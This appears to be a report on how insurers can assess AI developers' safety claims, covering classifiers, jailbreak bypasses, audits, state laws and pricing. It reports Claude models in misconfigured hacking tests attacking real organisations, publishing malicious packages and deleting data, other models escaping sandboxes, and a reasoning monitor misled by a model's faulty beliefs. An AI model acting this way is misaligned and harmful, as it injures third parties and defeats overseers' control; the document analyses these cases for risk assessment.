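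When a model has both refusal training and classifiers, an attacker has to get past both. If an attack gets past the refusals 10 per cent of the time and the classifiers 3 per cent of the time, it gets past both only 0.3 per cent of the time, provided the two failures are independent. They probably aren't, since a disguised request that gets past the refusals may well get past the classifiers too. An underwriter should therefore ask for a test of the whole system instead of multiplying the separate failure rates.

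In account monitoring, staff and software look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and the developer can then close the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its other safeguards. Because the paper covers disrupted operations, readers cannot tell from it how many others went unnoticed. Monitoring may come too late to prevent the first harm, but it can limit how much an attacker does afterwards.

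### Measuring how well safeguards work

The most obvious measure of safeguards is the share of attacks they stop, but that share depends heavily on which attacks the testers use. When Anthropic ran Fable 5.1's classifiers on a collection of harmful hacking conversations, the classifiers scored at the top of the scale. This shows that they detect the kinds of harm Anthropic had in mind. It is weaker evidence that they would stop people who deliberately disguise what they are doing, which Anthropic tests separately.

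In June 2026, the American government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide, after researchers at Amazon had got past the model's safeguards by disguising their requests. The model had identified software flaws and, in one case, supplied an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added a new classifier that blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure applies only to one known technique, not to attacks in general.

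Even a 99 per cent block rate gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer should notice an account that its filters have blocked dozens of times, so the value of the block rate depends partly on monitoring. According to Poireault, Anthropic also said that the information from attempts that do succeed would not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

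Another measure is the number of hours skilled people need to find a bypass, which is closer to what an attacker would have to spend. If a specialist who charges $200 an hour needs 500 hours, the bypass costs $100,000 to find, which would deter a petty criminal but not a gang that expects a ransom of several million. This measure overstates the cost to later attackers, who can copy a published method for almost nothing until the developer repairs the safeguard.

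Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic judged that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* relays the company's statement that testing had found no universal jailbreak, roughly a bypass that works across many kinds of request. The government acted on Amazon's report within days of the launch. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, because a narrow bypass can still do damage, but an underwriter who had read "no universal jailbreak" as "no jailbreak" would have been surprised. The number of testers, their skill and the hours they spent would be more useful to an underwriter than either of Anthropic's phrases.

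Bypasses also differ in how much harm they allow. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If developers adopt a common scale, insurers could count serious failures separately from trivial ones. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity bypass for Fable 5.1.

False alarms matter to an insurer, even though they injure nobody, because they give the developer a reason to loosen its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate permitted from forbidden biology, consulting experts, retraining the classifier and checking that it still generally responded to harmful content.

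The newest version, Fable 5.2, again blocks less. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives early figures of about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60 per cent for cybersecurity and 40 per cent for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be right, but the fall in blocks is not evidence for it, because a filter can block less by being more accurate or by being more lenient. An underwriter would need to see both versions tested on the same attacks.

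The last measure is the time a developer takes to repair a safeguard. After the Amazon report, the export controls lasted 19 days. That period included dealings with the government as well as engineering, so it is only a rough guide to how fast Anthropic can repair a classifier. If a safeguard stayed broken for 19 days while the model remained on sale, the insurer would carry the higher risk for about 5 per cent of a one-year policy. Poireault reports that Anthropic admitted the new classifier flagged more innocent requests during routine coding. Complaints about such false alarms can later lead a company to loosen a filter.

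### One model sold with different safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, are the clearest example of a safeguard claim. Customers can access the model in three ways.

| Product | Who can use it | Main protection against misuse for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Classifiers block high-risk tasks, and an older model answers instead |
| Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that Anthropic has vetted | The vetting, with looser safeguards |
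| Claude Security | Any Claude Enterprise customer | The product is built for scanning code and tracking repairs |

Pogorelec reports that in an Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. An insurer has no reason to think that the model inside Fable 5.2 is any less able. If one product deserves a lower premium for misuse, the reason has to be its safeguards and who its customers are.

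When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about hacking, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. Fable 5.1 used the same arrangement, and its classifiers responded consistently in every hacking test. It therefore scored almost the same as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that it gave no more help with hacking than the older model did.

This conclusion holds only while the classifiers work, even though it sounds like an inability argument. If they fail, the insurer faces the risk that comes with Mythos instead of the lower, but not zero, risk that comes with Opus 4.8. Strong models can differ widely in capability. Anthropic tested whether models could turn known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, with its outer defences removed, into working exploits. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts with its safeguards off, compared with 131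 for Opus 5.

The insurer also needs to know which requests the developer means to block. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search for flaws in source code because this mostly helps defenders. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often work. A criminal could therefore use Fable to find a flaw in published source code, then write the exploit without Fable's help. No safeguard would have failed, but the hospital that was attacked might still sue. Anthropic has published a list of the harms that its classifiers are and are not meant to prevent, and an underwriter could compare that list with the losses the policy covers.

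Insurers need different evidence to assess vetting. Organisations apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so Anthropic knows who they are. But a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password could misuse an approved account, and would face looser safeguards than a Fable user does. Mythos has fewer users but each can do more, so it isn't obvious which product is safer to insure. That depends on how carefully Anthropic checks applicants and how closely it monitors them afterwards.

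### What the insurer is relying on

An inability argument concerns the model itself, while a safeguard claim also depends on the developer keeping the safeguards running. The developer can switch off its classifiers, as it does for tests, or weaken them to please customers, and attackers will keep looking for ways around them. The underwriter therefore has to judge both how the safeguards performed when tested and whether the company will maintain them throughout the policy.

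Theft is a particular problem, because a thief who copied Fable's weights (the files that contain the trained model) would also have Mythos. Evidence about safeguards is therefore incomplete without evidence about the security of those files. METR found commitments to protect model weights in all twelve company policies except Naver's.

For an insurer, a clear advantage of safeguards is that a developer can usually repair them. The new June 2026 classifier restored much of the protection that Amazon's researchers had shown was missing. If testers discover that a supposedly incapable model can attack a hospital, the developer cannot make the original claim true by adding a filter. It has to retrain the model or rely on safeguards from then on.

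Safeguards also produce records that a developer can show an insurer, such as how many requests it blocked each month, how many accounts it closed and how long each repair took. A sudden fall in blocked requests would give the insurer a reason to ask questions before anyone filed a claim. Inability produces no comparable records, because a model that has never helped with an attack may be incapable of helping or may never have been asked to.

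However, the records have gaps. An attack that every safeguard missed will look like ordinary use unless somebody searches for it later. Developers may also delete the evidence too soon. Forrester reports that Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hospital might need months to trace an attack and sue, so an insurer would want the developer to extend the retention period for relevant conversations as soon as either company learns of an incident.

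### Limits outside the model

A third kind of evidence is enforced limits, which hold no matter what the model tries. Trout and colleagues distinguish guaranteed defences from heuristic ones. A defence is guaranteed if the system's design makes the harmful action impossible. Refusal training and classifiers are heuristic, since they work most of the time but nobody can rule out an input that defeats them.

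A shop might use an AI agent to issue refunds. The shop could instruct the agent never to refund more than $200, and the agent would probably obey until a clever customer persuaded it to break the rule. Or the shop could set its payment system to reject any refund above $200 and to stop after 50 refunds a day. Then the agent cannot refund more than $10,000 a day, even if a customer manipulates it completely. An insurer can use that number directly because it caps the daily loss.

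Enforced limits help deployers more than developers. The shop can enforce limits through its own payment system, but the developer that sells access to a model cannot stop an attacker from copying the model's advice and using it on another computer. The developer's defence against the hospital's lawsuit therefore still depends on refusals, classifiers and monitoring.

Calling a limit "guaranteed" also assumes that the limit exists and that its software has no exploitable flaw. OpenAI's models found such a flaw when they escaped from their test environment in July 2026. Mythos 5.1 did something similar on a smaller scale when it read files outside its environment during an outside partner's test. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity. For models that are good at finding flaws, an underwriter should ask what the limit consists of and who has tried to break it.

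### The test environments that were online

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skill. Everyone had assumed a limit that was not there. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident.

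The same outside partner built all the tests, each a capture-the-flag challenge with a fictional scenario and target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests. The models worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours per run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth case involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

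Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had instead concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

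Underwriters need to know whether the configuration error was the whole cause, because if the model's behaviour contributed, fixing the error would still leave a risk wherever another limit is missing. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in simulation, its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did better but still took a severely harmful action roughly 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

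Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught two but missed the worst one. Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and this faulty reasoning also misled the monitor, so the model's and the monitor's failures were related.

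Anthropic's first scan of its records covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company found it in August, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. An insurer that had covered Anthropic from January would have had a possible claim for seven months without knowing it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the misconfigured tests from one by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it then took unauthorised actions. An applicant that relies on isolation should therefore be able to say which connections it has left open on purpose, and show the result of trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. This check takes minutes and would probably have exposed the error in Anthropic's tests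 before any model ran.

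## Verification by outside testers and auditors

An underwriter who reads only a developer's own tests is relying on a company that gains when the results look good. Outsiders can check the work, but they depend on the developer for access to the model, and that access limits what they can conclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. They rarely assessed safeguards, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the testers back.

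The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says outside testing can build confidence in safety claims but does not replace a company's own safety processes.

### What an outside tester has to be given

Suppose the applicant claims its model cannot break into a hospital's network. The tester first needs a version of the model that will try instead of refusing. The developer can switch classifiers off for one account, but removing refusals usually means supplying a different version that has been trained to comply.

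The tester also needs enough time and computing power to elicit the model's capabilities properly, because a few runs prove little. A model that succeeds in 26 per cent of attempts, which is often enough to be useful to a criminal, will still fail every attempt in about one in twenty tests of ten runs each.

If the claim has to hold even after the model is stolen, the tester needs permission to retrain it, as OpenAI retrained gpt-oss. A developer may hesitate to agree, because if retraining brings out the dangerous capability, someone has to guard the more dangerous model.

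If the claim rests on filtered training data, the tester needs to see the filter and all of the data, not just a sample. If 1,000 dangerous documents remain among a billion, a random sample of a million will contain one on average, and the tester may easily find none.

To check a safeguard, the tester needs the public product with every protection on and permission to attack it repeatedly. Developers normally close accounts that do this, so the tester and developer have to agree on the test beforehand. But a test arranged in advance may not show whether account monitoring works, so some of the attacks should come from ordinary-looking accounts that the monitoring staff do not know about. Afterwards, the tester needs the logs to see whether the attacks raised an alarm and how long staff took to respond.

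The tester then has to establish that customers get the system that passed the test. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a developer changes a filter, a tool or a written instruction after the audit. They want auditors to build a statistical profile of the audited model's outputs and compare it with the deployed model's. This could expose a swapped model, but it could miss a loosened filter, because the model behind the filter would be the same. Repeating the original attacks on the live product would help. If 10 in 1,000 got through during the audit and 40 in 1,000 get through now, the system has probably changed.

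Testing one product can also miss a developer's riskiest work. A liability policy may cover everything the developer does, including work on unreleased models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an audit of the public version of ChatGPT would have done little to predict that loss.

### Who does this work now

To check a claim that a model cannot do serious hacking, an underwriter would probably start with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The British government funds AISI, so its income does not depend on pleasing developers, though developers choose whether to take part. AISI publishes findings such as the Zero Energy results, which an insurer can use to reject a false claim of inability. But an insurer cannot count on AISI to test a particular applicant, and AISI does not choose its tests to match the losses that lead to lawsuits. American insurers may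 eventually have a similar source. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that President Trump signed an order in June creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

METR, a non-profit, measures how well models work on their own and publishes its findings. It has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits of a frontier developer. It is more relevant to an underwriter than METR's measurements of software skill, because in it METR examined the developer's reasoning about a risk. METR has also investigated the Hugging Face incident. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. METR conducted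 it using a model from the same family as those that carried out the attack.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes outside auditing and develops methods for it. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched it in January 2026. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that it had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff. Its funders include AIUC and employees of leading AI companies. An interview summary, TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), adds that AVERI accepts computing credits from frontier developers but no cash. For now, an insurer can more readily get an auditing method from AVERI than an assessment of a particular model.

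Certifiers who use AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, work mainly for businesses that sell or deploy agents. The business pays for an audit of its controls and for tests in which people try to make the agent misbehave. The public learns that the product has a certificate, but usually little about how it performed in the tests. An insurer could use the certificate and the full test report to price cover for losses such as unauthorised payments, but the certificate is no evidence that the underlying model lacks a dangerous capability.

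Trout and colleagues advise underwriters to consider which standards an applicant's auditors used, and to use audit reports to speed up underwriting. The advice is reasonable, though it favours AIUC, Trout's employer.

People from these organisations work together. Two AIUC employees and three people from METR co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' paper, and four people from AVERI helped write Trout and colleagues' report. This is natural in a small field and no sign of bad faith, but an underwriter who wants two independent opinions should check who works with whom.

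### Four grades of audit

An insurer needs to know how thorough an audit was as well as whether the developer passed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost estimates loose.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; remote use of several versions, filters on or off, some internal documents | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
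| AAL-2 | Months; all safeguards removable, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

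An underwriter could easily mistake an AAL-1 report for verification that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for this level is that a three-week evaluation found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An audit at this level cannot detect skills that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, and those are the skills most likely to make a claim of absence false. An insurer should therefore treat the conclusion only as a description of three weeks of testing.

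At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, look for sandbagging and check most or all of the safety case. They also confirm that the audited model is the deployed one, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. An insurer can accept that assumption more easily than a regulator can, because the insurer may have a remedy against an applicant who lies. AAL-2 therefore seems to be the lowest level that could justify a discount for a capability-absence claim. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year if companies invested in it, and considered AAL-3 very difficult at best.

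Even the cheapest audit costs more than the $200,000 premium in the hospital example, so no insurer would pay for one to write that policy alone. But a large developer that bought $300 million of cover at the same rate, 2 per cent of the limit, would pay $6 million a year, and a $1 million audit would cost a sixth of the premium. Several insurers could share the report. Smaller developers would need a narrower, cheaper test of the one hazard that worries the underwriter.

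Any discount also has to end when the audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues think some findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to state the conditions under which it stays valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

### Gallagher Re and the restricted models

Gallagher Re's criticism of existing tests comes from a June 2026 report, which argues that restricted models make matters worse. Pocock, in *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, treats Mythos as a new category beside open-source, open-weight and proprietary models: one that only chosen partners can use. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) sets out the five gaps that the broker found in testing by benchmark, meaning a fixed set of scored tasks:

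- Benchmarks measure performance, so a model with a high score can still invent facts or act inconsistently.
- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which inflates the scores.
- Narrow tests push models to become alike, which concentrates an insurer's risk.
- Nobody measures whether many policyholders' systems would fail at the same time.
- Users can give a model an effectively infinite range of inputs, and fixed guardrails cannot cover them all.

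The scores have also bunched near the top, so an underwriter cannot use them to tell a good risk from a bad one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 95 per cent on a well-known science test, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gets about 98 per cent on a programming test.

Some of these gaps matter less for dangerous capabilities than for everyday errors. Inflated scores, for example, mislead an insurer that wants a reliable customer-service agent, but on a test of hacking skill they make the model look more dangerous than it is, so they will not produce a false claim of inability. The endless range of inputs is a more serious problem, because users may disguise a request in a way that no tester thought of and so get past a safeguard.

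Gallagher Re's point about restricted models is weaker if it means that a model has to be widely available before anyone can price it. An underwriter doesn't need to use Mythos personally, as long as someone competent has examined the model, asked the questions an insurer would ask, and can share the answers. AISI had already tested Mythos and published its findings, though Global Reinsurance reports that Gallagher Re knew this and still called for independent third parties to have access.

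Private access for one trusted evaluator might be almost enough to check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The hard part is elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. One team with months of time, the right to retrain the model and a version without refusals would probably learn more than ten teams with ordinary accounts. A second laboratory could repeat a random part of the work to catch mistakes.

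Finding failures in safeguards depends largely on the variety of attackers. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards despite Anthropic's own testing, and another group with different habits might find another way through. The vetted organisations that use Mythos could provide some of this variety if Anthropic let them report failures to insurers as well as to the company.

Relying on one evaluator also gives the developer power over it. The developer could withdraw access after an unwelcome result, and no other evaluator could take over. An insurer could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to maintain the evaluator's access throughout the policy term.

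Even a perfect test of Mythos would not answer all of Gallagher Re's questions, because how often a system fails in daily use depends partly on the business that deploys it, and one laboratory cannot observe every deployment. The broker wants tests that use real-world inputs and are repeated as models change. Pocock told Global Reinsurance that without better evaluation, the market might treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. That would favour the largest companies even if others were safer.

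Running Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Gallagher Re. Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for an audit is 60 times as much. Simple comparisons like the index could help an underwriter decide which applicants need an audit, but they could not replace one.

### Who pays the tester

When a developer pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the developer happy. Illinois and California have banned payment that depends on the audit's result, but the auditor will still want next year's contract. A firm that earns half its income from one developer might soften a finding without anyone asking it to.

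Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, earn money from a range of clients, and wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. They also suggest standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

Free computing credits create a milder form of the same problem. They are less tempting than cash because testers cannot spend them on salaries. But METR's $400,000 shows how much computing an investigation can use, so a developer that supplies the credits could limit the investigation by supplying fewer. An underwriter should ask who set the budget and whether the tester ran out of credits.

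Anthropic has proposed pooled funding, in which developers or a government would pay into a common fund for evaluators. The proposal appears in *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A pool would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but the industry as a whole could still press for lenient evaluations if it controlled the fund.

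Insurers could also pay for outside testing, as they have before. Trout and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Insurers paid for fire damage, so they had good reason to want strict tests. American motor insurers later funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades, according to CSIS.

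UL does not fully avoid the conflict of interest, because manufacturers now pay it for testing, though its standards began with the insurers who bore the losses. Insurers also care mainly about harm that leads to claims, and may neglect injuries for which nobody can sue. Electrical goods are also easier to certify than AI models, which can gain new abilities after release.

AIUC is the nearest current equivalent, since it has an interest in both the standard and the policy. If a lax certificate leads to claims that AIUC has to pay, it will want to tighten the standard. That incentive is weaker if other insurers bear most of the risk, because AIUC could then gain more from selling certificates than it lost from bad ones. An insurer that accepts an AIUC-1 certificate should find out how much of the risk AIUC keeps.

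### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private auditor that a government has licensed or designated to assess AI systems. CSIS wants governments to license IVOs and speed up work on the standards they would apply. It mainly argues that insurers cannot tell whether an applicant's claimed controls exist, and that the other obstacles to insuring AI become easier to remove once they can.

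Licensing auditors could save insurers a lot of duplicated work. A small insurer cannot employ a team of hacking experts to judge whether an auditor is competent, but it can check whether the auditor has a licence. One audit could then serve several insurers and a regulator, and the government could withdraw the licence of an auditor who did careless work.

In a letter that the California committee quotes, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations objected that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with neither full standards nor enough resources. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, adds that assessors still find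 it notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what they intend.

That last objection is the most serious for claims that a model lacks a capability. A licence can confirm that an auditor is honest and qualified, but an honest auditor with weak elicitation will still miss a dangerous skill. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Licensing would therefore help more with safeguards, where much of the work is checking that filters are running, staff answer alerts and the company keeps its logs. When the claim is that a model lacks a capability, insurers should ask even a licensed auditor about its methods.

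### What the law requires

American states have begun to write rules for outside testing, but few of them produce the evidence an underwriter wants.

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Annual outside audits of large frontier developers from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | State agency sets criteria for designating IVOs by January 2028; nobody has to hire one |
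| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026 | State commission studies how to license IVOs |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Would set national standards for independent audits |

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) covers the two California laws. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that one of them, AB 1405, forbids unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. An insurer that hires its own testers in California should find out whether the ban applies to those testers.

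The federal bill's requirements vary with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That draft would have made large developers hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The bill may take a while to pass, since by 17 September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

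SB 813 could affect an insurer's losses even though it is voluntary. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under an identified standard relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from AI. If the hospital sued, the developer could offer a good audit as evidence that it had taken care. The hospital's lawyers could use the same audit against the developer if it listed weaknesses the developer had ignored. An underwriter should therefore read the recommendations in an audit report and ask what the applicant did about each one.

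Illinois has the only American law that requires audits of large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. A developer could pass by running every test it promised, even if those tests were too weak to find a dangerous skill. The framework also concerns catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The $20 million hospital lawsuit could fall well below both thresholds.

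The Illinois audits could still be useful to insurers. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The public will see only a summary and a redacted report. But the developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so an underwriter can ask to read it before offering a quote.

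## Pricing with few recorded losses

The 1 in 100 yearly chance of a lawsuit in the hospital example was invented. Actuaries, who estimate such chances for insurers, normally work from past insurance claims. There have been too few claims involving AI models to do that, and the models keep changing.

### From past claims to an expected loss

An actuary estimates how often claims happen (frequency) and what an average claim costs (severity). If a motor insurer covers 100,000 cars and pays 5,000 claims averaging $4,000, the frequency is 5 per cent and the expected loss is $200 a car. The actuary then adjusts for trends such as rising repair costs. With this many claims, chance alone would typically move the yearly count by only about 70.

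Suppose 20 AI developers each buy a one-year policy and none of them has a claim. The true frequency is probably not zero. If each developer had a 14 per cent chance of a claim, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them had one. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance was below 1 per cent, the actuary would need about 300 policy-years without a claim. That would take these 20 developers 15 years, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

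Severity is hard to estimate because loss amounts are rarely public. Companies settle many cases privately, other lawsuits take years, and Trout and colleagues note that public incident databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs. But an insurer can use figures from similar losses that did not involve AI, as Trout and colleagues suggest for data breaches and bad financial advice. For example, a hospital whose network goes down loses much the same amount whether or not the attacker used a model.

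Frequency is harder to estimate than severity, because the number of past attacks does not show how many more a new model will make possible. For the worst harms, such as a novel biological weapon made with a model's help, insurers have no past AI losses from which to estimate either.

### How far a model can change in one policy year

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) reports that the longest horizon in its first dataset doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that are largely about software. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

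At the older rate, the horizon slightly more than triples during a one-year policy. At the newer rate it grows tenfold.

Suppose a developer whose best model has a 27-hour horizon tells an insurer that its models cannot complete a hacking task that takes an expert 100 hours. If hacking skill followed METR's trend, the developer's newest model would reach 100 hours in just under seven months at the newer rate, within the policy year. At the older rate it would take 13 months, and the policy would already have ended. The claim could become false sooner, because a criminal may accept a success rate far below one half.

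The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. That would mean horizons grow roughly eightfold to thirteenfold a year. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the 100-hour example, the crossing could therefore come anywhere from about two and a half to 11 months after the policy starts.

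Equal multiples of a time horizon are not equally difficult to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Progress also depends on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answer. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. A claim that rests on a model's poor judgement, such as Anthropic's claim about novel biological weapons, may therefore stay true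 for longer than a claim about hacking, where an attacker soon knows whether a method worked.

Claims data arrive too late for actuaries to use them to price current models. If the lawsuits from a 2026 policy finish in 2029, the insurer will learn the loss rate of models that developers no longer sell.

### What a year without losses shows

Suppose an underwriter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can carry out the hospital attack. If it can, the chance of a lawsuit is 1 in 100 a year. After a year without a lawsuit, the underwriter should lower the probability that the model is capable from 50 per cent to about 49.7 per cent, which hardly justifies a discount.

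A model may have few recorded losses because it lacks the dangerous capability, because its safeguards held, or because no competent attacker tried. An attack may also have succeeded without anyone noticing, as happened for seven months with Anthropic's fourth test incident.

The underwriter needs to know how many serious attempts testers have made to elicit the dangerous capability. Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that the model has the capability, and that each attempt on a capable model would succeed 5 per cent of the time. If 100 competent testers try independently with the safeguards off and all fail, that chance falls below 1 per cent. A good test is therefore much stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability than years without a lawsuit.

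A year without losses is better evidence that safeguards work than that the model lacks a dangerous capability, provided the developer recorded how many attempts the safeguards blocked. An underwriter learns something about the developer's filters if they blocked 2,000 serious attempts and no harm followed, but almost nothing if they blocked none.

A confirmed loss also affects the two claims differently. If the model carried out even one attack on a hospital, the claim that it lacks the capability is false. For the claim about safeguards, an attack that got through gives the actuary a first estimate of the failure rate, such as one in 2,001 if the safeguards stopped 2,000 others.

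### Incident databases

Since few claims exist, insurers can look at incidents that never became claims. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies underwriters with evidence about AI risk, coded 357 publicly reported incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 by whether a standard security control, such as software patching or a second login step, would have helped. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that no such control applied in 329 cases and that one would have helped only partly in the other 28.

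The count is a warning to insurers that plan to reuse their cyber questionnaires, because patching a server does not stop a chatbot from inventing a legal citation. Kenneally tested only the standard cyber controls, so the count does not show that AI-specific safeguards fail. Her company also benefits if insurers think they need something new. She also found that harmful outputs were a small share of all incidents but a much larger share of the most severe ones.

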